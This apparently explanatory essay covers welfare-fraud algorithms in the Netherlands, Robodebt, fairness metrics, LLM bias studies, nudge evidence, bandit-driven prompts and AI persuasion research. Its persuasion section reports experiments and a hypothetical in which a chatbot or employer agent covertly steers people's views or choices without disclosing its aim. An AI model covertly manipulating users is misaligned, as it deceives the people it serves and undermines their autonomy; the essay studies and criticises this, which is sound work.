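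The model was one of the methods for selecting parents, but the extent of its role is unknown, according to Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that has obtained and tested several welfare algorithms. Civil servants also searched for suspects by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later found that parents of foreign descent had been up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

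The number of victims is also uncertain. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, while Amnesty International reports that 42,000 people had come forward by June 2021. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

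The newspaper NRC found that officials later wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). At €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. The finance ministry did not expressly deny this, but said nobody could establish a number without reassessing every file.

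Real victims are still waiting for compensation. In September 2026 the foundation handling many of the claims for extra compensation was completing about 300 a month, but needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the end-of-2027 target (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). Two months later a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, raised the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

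### Rotterdam's risk model

Rotterdam used a more elaborate model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of the person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. The city trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions, and each tree corrected some of the errors of those before it. Each year the city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average. Some received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

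The city found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random, according to internal documents obtained by Lighthouse Reports. Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken some rule, deliberately or not. If the model raised that share to about 32% among the people it selected, roughly 680 of every 1,000 people investigated had broken no rule.

The training data help explain this. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, a much higher share than among recipients in general, because many investigations began with tips or targeted particular groups. Age affected the score more than any other input, but only 52 of the cases involved people under 27, so the model's scores for young people were largely extrapolated.

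Lighthouse Reports tested the effect of a single input by making two copies of the data, setting that input to a different value for everyone in each copy, and running both through the model. People were more than twice as likely to exceed the threshold when their Dutch was recorded as poor rather than good. Ethnicity was not an input, but language is a strong proxy for it among Dutch welfare recipients. The journalists could not see who had broken the rules, so they could show whom the model flagged but not whether its error rate was higher for migrants.

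Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but never ran the test. It paused the model in 2021, and the entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Reexamining benefit recipients*, gives February 2022 as the end date. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have spotted the biases beforehand by examining the model's categories. That is convincing for the language inputs, about 20 of which measured much the same thing. But it would have been harder to predict from a list of 315 inputs how the model's decision trees would combine them.

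### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it designed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. It used only 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

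The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
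| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Among people whose applications need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Among the people it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the top three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both results are correct. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the comparison deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones, and the measures give conflicting results when base rates differ like this.

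In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with 200 offenders in A and 100 in B. A model flags 80% of the offenders in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group are offenders.

In group A, the system flags 160 offenders and 160 of the 800 innocent people, a false-positive rate of 20%. In group B, it flags 80 offenders and 80 of the 900 innocent people, a rate of 8.9%, so an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be accused as one in group B. The operator could equalise the two rates by cutting A's false positives to 71, but then 69% of the flags in A would be correct, compared with only 50% in B.

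The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If two groups offend at different rates, a model cannot have the same false-positive rate, the same share of correct flags and the same share of offenders caught in both groups, unless it makes no false accusations or catches nobody. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores in 2016. A more accurate model can narrow several of these gaps at once, though it can't close all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another.

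The base rates also depend on human judgement. If past caseworkers were quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, the recorded base rate for migrants will be higher than the true one, and no fairness formula can detect that error from the same data.

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, so that needless investigations would fall evenly on each group. In training, the city gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown, which the city had not checked for.

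In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Chance may explain part of this reversal, because splitting 1,600 applications by sex or nationality and counting only the errors leaves fairly small groups.

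Accounts conflict on how accurate the pilot was. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It suspects the threshold was too low, because over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam describes fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, but calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Neither account gives the number of people the pilot harmed. Staff reviewed each flag before investigating, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, so a wrong score did not lead directly to a refusal.

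The city cancelled Smart Check in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. It returned to relying on caseworkers alone, although its own tests had shown that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center that this was "a bit like no decision".

A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the project on different grounds, writing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, even if a system caught 90% of fraud and wrongly flagged only 5% of honest applicants, nearly two-thirds of the people it flagged would be honest. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. It argues that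 profiling targets people for resembling past offenders, whatever they have done themselves.

The strength of that argument depends on what would replace the model. Caseworkers also judge applicants by their resemblance to others, though less visibly, and Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to compare with them. Random checks would avoid profiling, but if 3% of applicants had committed fraud, about 97 of every 100 checks would fall on people who had not.

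### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by simple arithmetic, without AI or predictions. The software divided a person's annual income, as reported to the tax office, by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight. If that was more than the fortnightly income they had declared while on benefits, they received a request to explain the difference. If they could not produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the software calculated a debt.

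Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully declared no income. Her annual income was A$26,000, so averaging it over the year made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, which produced a false debt. Running the calculation again would have given the same result. The method works only for people with steady earnings all year, and many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady.

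In a 2019 court case over Robodebt, the Australian government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to refunds and cancelled debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

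A caseworker with an hour for the case could have spotted the woman's false debt by checking the date she lost her job. Robodebt saved money by removing most of those checks and making recipients prove the software wrong. A language model could do this check for a few cents by reading a dismissal letter and matching it to the right fortnights.

### Language models as judges of people

A language model in that role would have to apply rules consistently, and tests in 2025 gave mixed results. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme took 500 hard questions from real court cases and put each one to leading models repeatedly in identical words. The models' answers sometimes favoured one side and sometimes the other, even on settings meant to remove randomness. The models would probably be steadier on routine cases such as late arrivals,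 but people most need a consistent judge in close cases like those tested, because an accusation could go either way.

Models can also follow rules more strictly than people do. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to American federal judges. Precedent strongly influenced the model but a sympathetic defendant did not, the reverse of what happened with the judges. Whether that makes the model a better judge depends on the rule. Strictness protects people from favouritism, but a strict reader of the Dutch childcare rules would have reclaimed a family's entire benefit over a missing signature.

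Evidence on bias comes mostly from hiring, where researchers can change the name on a CV and keep everything else the same. Jiafu An and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. Among equally qualified candidates, the models generally scored women higher than men, and Black men lower than white men. The differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. This effect is small for one applicant but adds up over thousands of decisions, especially if many employers use the same model.

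In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that an instruction to avoid discrimination removed most of the bias when hiring prompts were simple. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. They reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by altering the model's internal processing to suppress information about race and gender.

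The two studies disagree about how models treat Black men, and the instructions given with the CV can change the result. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may behave differently. An operator therefore can't rely on a published bias score for its own system, just as Amsterdam couldn't rely on its tests before the pilot. The operator would have to test its full prompt, with its own rules and real records.

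An operator can run such tests by submitting the same record ten times, changing the name or the dialect, and seeing whether the verdict changes. At 2025 prices, ten readings of a full day's transcript cost about four cents. If the verdicts differ, the record is too ambiguous to support a sanction without a person looking into it. Even if they agree, someone still needs to check the record, since an error in the transcript will affect all ten readings.

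## Nudges and timed prompts

An operator that has scored someone can respond with just a message, such as a note that most colleagues have already filed their timesheets. Researchers and governments tested hundreds of such nudges before any AI agent could send one. The results give a rough idea of how much an agent's messages could change behaviour, not counting any gain from choosing a different message for each person.

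### How much nudges change behaviour

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of how well nudges work. It pooled more than 400 measured effects from over 200 publications, covering about two million people. After a correction to the data, the average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.43, meaning that the averages of the groups with and without the nudge differed by 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average nudged person scores higher than about 67% of people without the nudge. The paper also estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire.

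Critics replied that much of this average was due to publication bias, which arises when successful trials are published more often than failures. Suppose a reminder letter truly raises the share of people who join a pension scheme from 26% to 27%. A hundred teams test it, each on 500 people who get the letter and 500 who don't. With groups this small, a difference must reach about 5.5 percentage points to count as statistically significant. About five teams will find a difference that large by luck, and their results will average about 6.7 points. If only those five publish, readers will see five successful trials that agree, and will overestimate the effect almost sevenfold. With 10,000 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 1.2 points, so luck can exaggerate the published results much less.

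Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their method fits many models of how results might go unpublished and gives most weight to those that best predict the published data. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study.

| Type of nudge | Example | d before correction | d after correction |
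|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Enrolling people by default | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance | Sending a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All nudges | | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The paper's title overstates its results. For all nudges combined, the data barely favoured either an average effect or no average effect. The evidence against an average effect was strong for nudges that give information, moderate for those that offer assistance, and inconclusive for those that change the structure of a choice, where the plausible range ran up to 0.43. Most of what an AI agent sends is information or assistance. An operator can also let its agent set defaults, such as a rota that stands unless the worker objects, and the evidence for these is better.

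Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also put the corrected average effect at about zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. An average near zero then implies about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, yet 91% of the measured effects are positive. Under that assumption, the mismatch means that researchers left the harmful results unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any did harm.

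Replication Index's own estimate, based only on positive results, is 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This is good evidence that some nudges work, but it is a poor forecast for a new nudge because the operator can't know in advance that the result will be positive.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that any average over such different nudges is meaningless, even if corrected. For example, in one trial in the pool, customers ate more on days when a canteen served larger portions, with a huge effect of d = 3.08. Replication Index explains that everyone who finished the main dish got the same maximum score, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated d. When measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

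In *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided most of these difficulties by obtaining the full trial records of two American government nudge units, including unpublished trials. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The nudges in the journal trials raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap, and differences in the kinds of nudge explained most of the rest.

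In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the median academic nudge reached 484 people and the median government nudge reached 10,006. The paper estimates that an academic trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. The comparison leaves out changes to defaults, so the 1.4-point effect comes mostly from letters and emails, which are the closest match to an agent's messages. For a tax office writing to a million people, an effect of that size means 14,000 extra responses at almost no cost, while a shop with ten staff would probably notice no difference.

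Larger syntheses since then have also found small effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after, although the pool included financial incentives and training as well as nudges. A second synthesis, by Hu and colleagues, covered 1,638 studies of nudges and about 30 million people. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, its average effect was 0.27, which remained after one method of correction but fell to 0.004 after another. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can lower the estimate too much.

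Some nudges have small effects that last. Mertens and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 600,000 American households, in which regular letters comparing each household's energy use with its neighbours' cut consumption by 2% on average. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that once such letters stop, their effect decays by 10 to 20% a year. At that rate, a 2% saving would still be at least 1.6% after a year.

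### How an algorithm picks a prompt

A nudge with a small average effect may help some people a good deal and harm others. Mills's *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* describes a simple remedy used by school districts in the United States, which texted students about their financial aid applications. A short script chose each text according to whether the student had started, partly completed or finished the form. People wrote those rules in advance. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that instead learns by trial which action works best in which circumstances. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler facing several has to find out which pays best without losing too much on the others.

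The context is the information the system has when it chooses, such as the time, the weather and how far the person has walked that day. The actions are the prompts it can send. They should also include sending nothing, because the person might have gone for a walk anyway. The reward is the number the operator wants to raise, such as steps taken in the next half hour. The system also needs a rule for how often to exploit (send the prompt that has done best so far) and how often to explore (try another in case it is better).

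After each prompt, a simple bandit updates its estimate like this:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + [r − Q(x, a)] / N(x, a)

Q(x, a) is the average reward from prompt a in context x, r is the reward just observed, and N(x, a) is the number of times the system has sent that prompt in that context, including this time.

Suppose a system is choosing between two prompts on dry weekday afternoons. Prompt A suggests a walk to clear the head, and has been followed by an average of 200 steps over four tries. Prompt B tells the person that they are behind yesterday's total, and was followed by 150 steps on its only try. The system sends the prompt with the higher average, currently A, 90% of the time and picks between the two at random the rest of the time.

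In the first round it exploits, so it sends A. The person walks only 100 steps, and A's average drops to 200 + (100 − 200)/5 = 180. In the second round, on another dry afternoon, it explores and sends B. The person walks 350 steps, which raises B's average to 150 + (350 − 150)/2 = 250. B now has the higher average and becomes the usual choice on dry afternoons. The estimates for wet afternoons don't change. However, B's average comes from only two tries, and the person may have been walking for a reason unrelated to the prompt, such as getting to a bus stop.

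Many systems explore more efficiently with Thompson sampling. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible averages for each prompt, draws one value at random from each range, and sends the prompt with the highest draw. A prompt that has been tried only a few times has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and the system learns more about it. The system soon stops sending prompts that are clearly worse.

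### Trials on real people

Timed prompts can work at first and then wear off. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first HeartSteps trial, in which 37 adults wore activity trackers for 42 days. Up to five times a day, at times the users had chosen, the app randomly either suggested some activity or sent nothing. It sent no prompt if the person was already walking. This let the researchers compare moments with a prompt to similar moments without one.

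Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that a suggestion added an average of 35 steps over the next half hour, a 14% increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase was 66% at the start of the study. Most of that initial effect must have faded well before the end, because the average over the six weeks was only 14%.

A simple bandit algorithm adapts slowly when a prompt loses its effect. If a prompt has worked 50 times and then stops working, each new failure lowers its average success rate by only about a fiftieth. An operator can fix this by giving recent results more weight. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) goes further by modelling how people tire of a prompt and respond again after a break, so the algorithm can learn when not to send one.

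The first HeartSteps trial randomised its prompts and did not use people's responses to choose later ones. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial that tested whether learning from responses helps. The analysis included 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group got daily texts chosen by a bandit algorithm using Thompson sampling, a second got daily texts chosen at random from the same collection, and a third got only a weekly question about their mood. The algorithm chose texts using information including recent steps, previous messages, age and depression score, and its reward was the next day's step count.

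| Group | Daily steps at the start | Daily steps at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts chosen by the bandit | 3,197 | 3,803 | 19% |
| Texts chosen at random | 3,698 | 3,757 | 1.6% |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 | 3.9% |

Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the algorithm made the messages more effective, but their results leave room for doubt. Their statistical model estimates that the bandit's group started about 500 steps behind the random group and finished only 46 ahead. The starting difference was within the range of chance, but a group that happens to start low tends to rise without any help. The bandit also sent no motivational text on only 9% of occasions, compared with 24% in the random group, so its group received more messages as well as different ones.

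The trial also shows how little data a bandit algorithm has about any one person. Five feedback options, four motivation options and four times of day made 80 combinations, which allowed about two tries of each over 168 days. With so few tries, an algorithm can learn only by also using other people's responses. The model used to measure the gains assumed a straight-line trend, so it could not show whether the effect faded.

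A similar method appeared to help people with diabetes take their medicine in the REINFORCE trial, described in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024). The 60 participants received pill bottles that recorded when they took their tablets. Over six months, the 29 people who received texts chosen by the algorithm took 74.3% of their medicine on average, against 67.7% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). But the control group received no texts, so a fixed daily reminder might have done just as well.

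Patients in REINFORCE took about 91% of their medicine on days when the text mentioned their own recent record, compared with 76 to 81% on days with other kinds of message. The algorithm may have sent such texts to patients who were already taking their tablets, so the difference doesn't prove that feedback works best.

Developers have since added language models, which can write a new message each time. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) combines one with a contextual bandit. *Bloom* (2025) tested an exercise app that uses a language model. Both the treatment and control groups were more active during the four-week study than before it, and the comparison between them was inconclusive. People who join a study about exercise may well exercise more whichever app they get.

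*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a larger trial that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks, with an algorithm personalising the prompts for half of them. That should be long enough to show whether adaptive prompts keep working past the point where their effect faded in HeartSteps. So far, there is little evidence that personalised timing beats a sensible fixed schedule, and almost all of it comes from volunteers who wanted to walk more or take their medicine. Workers whose employer chose the goal may respond differently.

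### Sunstein's choice engines

Cass Sunstein sees a larger opportunity in helping people make occasional, expensive decisions. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), he argued that consumers often lack information and give too little weight to costs they will bear later, and that AI could save them money and time and protect their health by correcting both problems. A choice engine sorts the options and recommends those that suit a particular person, who remains free to pick another.

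Suppose one car costs $25,000 and uses $2,000 of fuel a year, and another costs $28,000 and uses $1,200. Over eight years the second is $3,400 cheaper, but a buyer who looks mainly at the price tag will choose the first. For someone who drives a quarter as much, the first is $1,400 cheaper over the same period. A single "best buy" label would mislead one of these buyers, while a choice engine that knew their mileage could advise both correctly. This is Sunstein's case for personalisation. The evidence for nudges is also strongest in cases like this, where the nudge changes how options are arranged and the buyer has to decide only once.

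The main objection is that the operator picks the goal. The bandit's formula doesn't require the reward to be good for the person. If the operator replaces steps walked with money spent, the same code will learn which message sells the most to each person, and at what hour. A car dealer's choice engine could rank the first car higher for everyone because it earns a larger commission. Even an operator with good intentions has to decide how much a buyer should care about comfort, or about fuel costs eight years away.

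Personalised nudges are also hard to notice or compare. If an app shows each customer a different list, a customer who gets a bad one has no standard list to compare it with. Mills describes three burdens on the people such a system steers: the effort of avoiding it, the effort of understanding it, and being experimented on. For example, a bandit algorithm that explores 10% of the time keeps sending some prompts that currently score worse than others.

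Sunstein accepts much of this. He warns that self-interested or badly informed designers could use AI to exploit the biases a choice engine is meant to correct, and that the AI may have biases of its own. His main safeguard is freedom of choice, which lets people reject a recommendation that doesn't suit them. Some option always has to come first, so the fair comparison for a choice engine is a showroom, where a salesperson already steers the buyer.

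In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein address secrecy with the publicity principle, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. It rules out any policy that its designer would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Openness need not make a nudge much less effective, since *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge.

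These replies are convincing for the car buyer, who can check the sums and go elsewhere, but weaker for a worker who gets forty prompts a week from an employer's agent, because ignoring them may affect the worker's score. The publicity principle is also harder to apply to a bandit algorithm, since nobody at the company chose the sequence of prompts that one worker received. The company could still publish the full set of prompts and the reward the algorithm maximises. The reward would be more informative for workers, because it shows what the system is designed to get them to do.

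## Influence through long-running conversation

An agent that talks with someone for weeks can find out why they ignored a prompt and try again, whereas a timed prompt has no further influence once the person has read or ignored it.

Suppose an employer wants more people to work on Sundays, and its agent already answers staff questions about rotas and pay. One worker tells the agent that she can't come in because there is no bus. The agent can mention the higher Sunday rate but not the shorter shifts. It can answer her objection by finding a colleague who drives past her house. Three weeks later it can recall that she is saving for a wedding and bring up the rate again. If it has also fixed two mistakes in her payslip by then, she may trust it, or even like it, and check less of what it tells her. In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside pointed out that an AI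 system also has an advantage over human persuaders because it doesn't tire and can adjust its messages using its conversations with everyone else.

The agent could do this openly, by telling her that management wants more Sunday staff and arguing the case. Or it could steer her covertly, by mentioning Sunday pay whenever they talk about money, without disclosing the aim. Two large experiments in 2026, one on open persuasion and one comparing it with covert steering, produced very different results.

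### Open persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with people of varying persuasive skill. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a model or a person. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

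| Persuader | Change in rating compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost.

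The models' advantage seems to come from volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' pace and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims they made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views shifted, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very poor at noticing when their partner made things up. The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from speed and length, so the claims may not be the cause. Even so, a worker who gets a 300-word reply to every objection has little chance of checking it.

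The AI also did better than human canvassers at raising small donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the influence faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

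### Eight weeks of covert steering

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. In the covert group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening, using only a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. Each user in one of those groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

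| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

The covert effect is so small that it is hard to tell from zero. (The 21 points are not comparable with the 13 in the debating experiment, because they count people who moved into the group of supporters, while the 13 measure average movement along a scale.)

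Persistence added so little partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers intervened to encourage the topic. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers gave all users an economics news story and suggested money-related topics to discuss.

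The rarity of persuasive messages can't be the whole explanation, though. Users whose earlier chats had suggested more openings received over twice as many of these messages as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. The messages were asides in conversations about something else, with a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A user planning a budget had little reason to stop and argue, so the chatbot rarely had an objection to answer.

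Some of the effect probably also wore off before the survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, and within a week it was 0.059. The researchers chose these groups afterwards, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the fading in the debating experiment. Any such fading would also bias the comparison towards the open conversation, whose effect had no time to fade. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned follow-up that would have shown how much of that effect lasted.

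A smaller test on the same platform gives a rough idea of how quickly such effects fade. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had told to present social media favourably to half of them. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 standard deviations after three weeks, still six times the effect of the covert conversation.

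An operator who wants to persuade people secretly can push only so hard. Even these brief asides made users slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They also made users slightly less willing to keep using it, although use did not measurably fall. People in the open conversation were far more aware of the persuasion but still changed their minds. An operator who wants to change someone's opinion may therefore do better to argue openly, if the person is willing to continue the conversation.

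That condition makes the trial a better guide to public assistants than to AI managers. A public chatbot mostly waits for users to raise a topic, but an employer's agent can bring up Sunday shifts with a worker every morning, and the worker can't easily switch to a different agent. The trial also made limited use of persistence, because the hidden instruction did not ask the chatbot to return to a user's earlier objections and the chatbot did not learn which arguments worked. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial of an agent that openly argues the same point with someone for weeks and remembers each reply.

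Small effects can still matter at scale. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect to that of campaign advertisements, which parties pay for even though each sways few voters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models with 19,145 participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that models in open conversations were more persuasive than advertisements.

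### Coaching that people asked for

Guidance may work differently when people want to change. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range) to either an automated app or human coaches for a year. Participants succeeded if they stayed below the diabetic range and met a target for weight loss, weight loss combined with exercise, or lower blood sugar. In the app group, 31.7% succeeded, compared with 31.9% in the human-coached group.

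The trial tested whether the app was "noninferior", meaning not worse than the coaches by more than 15 percentage points, a margin fixed in advance. The data rule out a shortfall of more than about 8 points, at the 95% level. A shortfall that large would still be a quarter of the coaches' success rate, so the app may be somewhat worse. The trial had no group without a programme, so it can't show how much either programme helped.

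*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) describes the app, Sweetch, which combined a connected bathroom scale, tools for tracking weight and activity, and notifications that an algorithm adapted using data such as the phone's location, movement and calendar. Sweetch was not a conversational agent, and the notifications were the part that most resembled a coach. Half of the 128 users surveyed agreed that the scale had helped them reach their goals, but only 29% said the same of the notifications. Much of the benefit may have come from people weighing themselves regularly.

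The review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that people using an app for diabetes prevention started sooner than people in a human-coached programme, and more of them finished (63.9% compared with 50.3%). However, 46.5% of the app group would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the app, according to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*. An automated system can apparently guide people towards a goal they already have, even when many of them would prefer a human coach.

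### Companion chatbots and dependence

Companies design companion chatbots to act as friends or partners, and the chatbots invite users' affection. They can comfort people in the short term. In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), talking to one eased loneliness about as much as interacting with another person.

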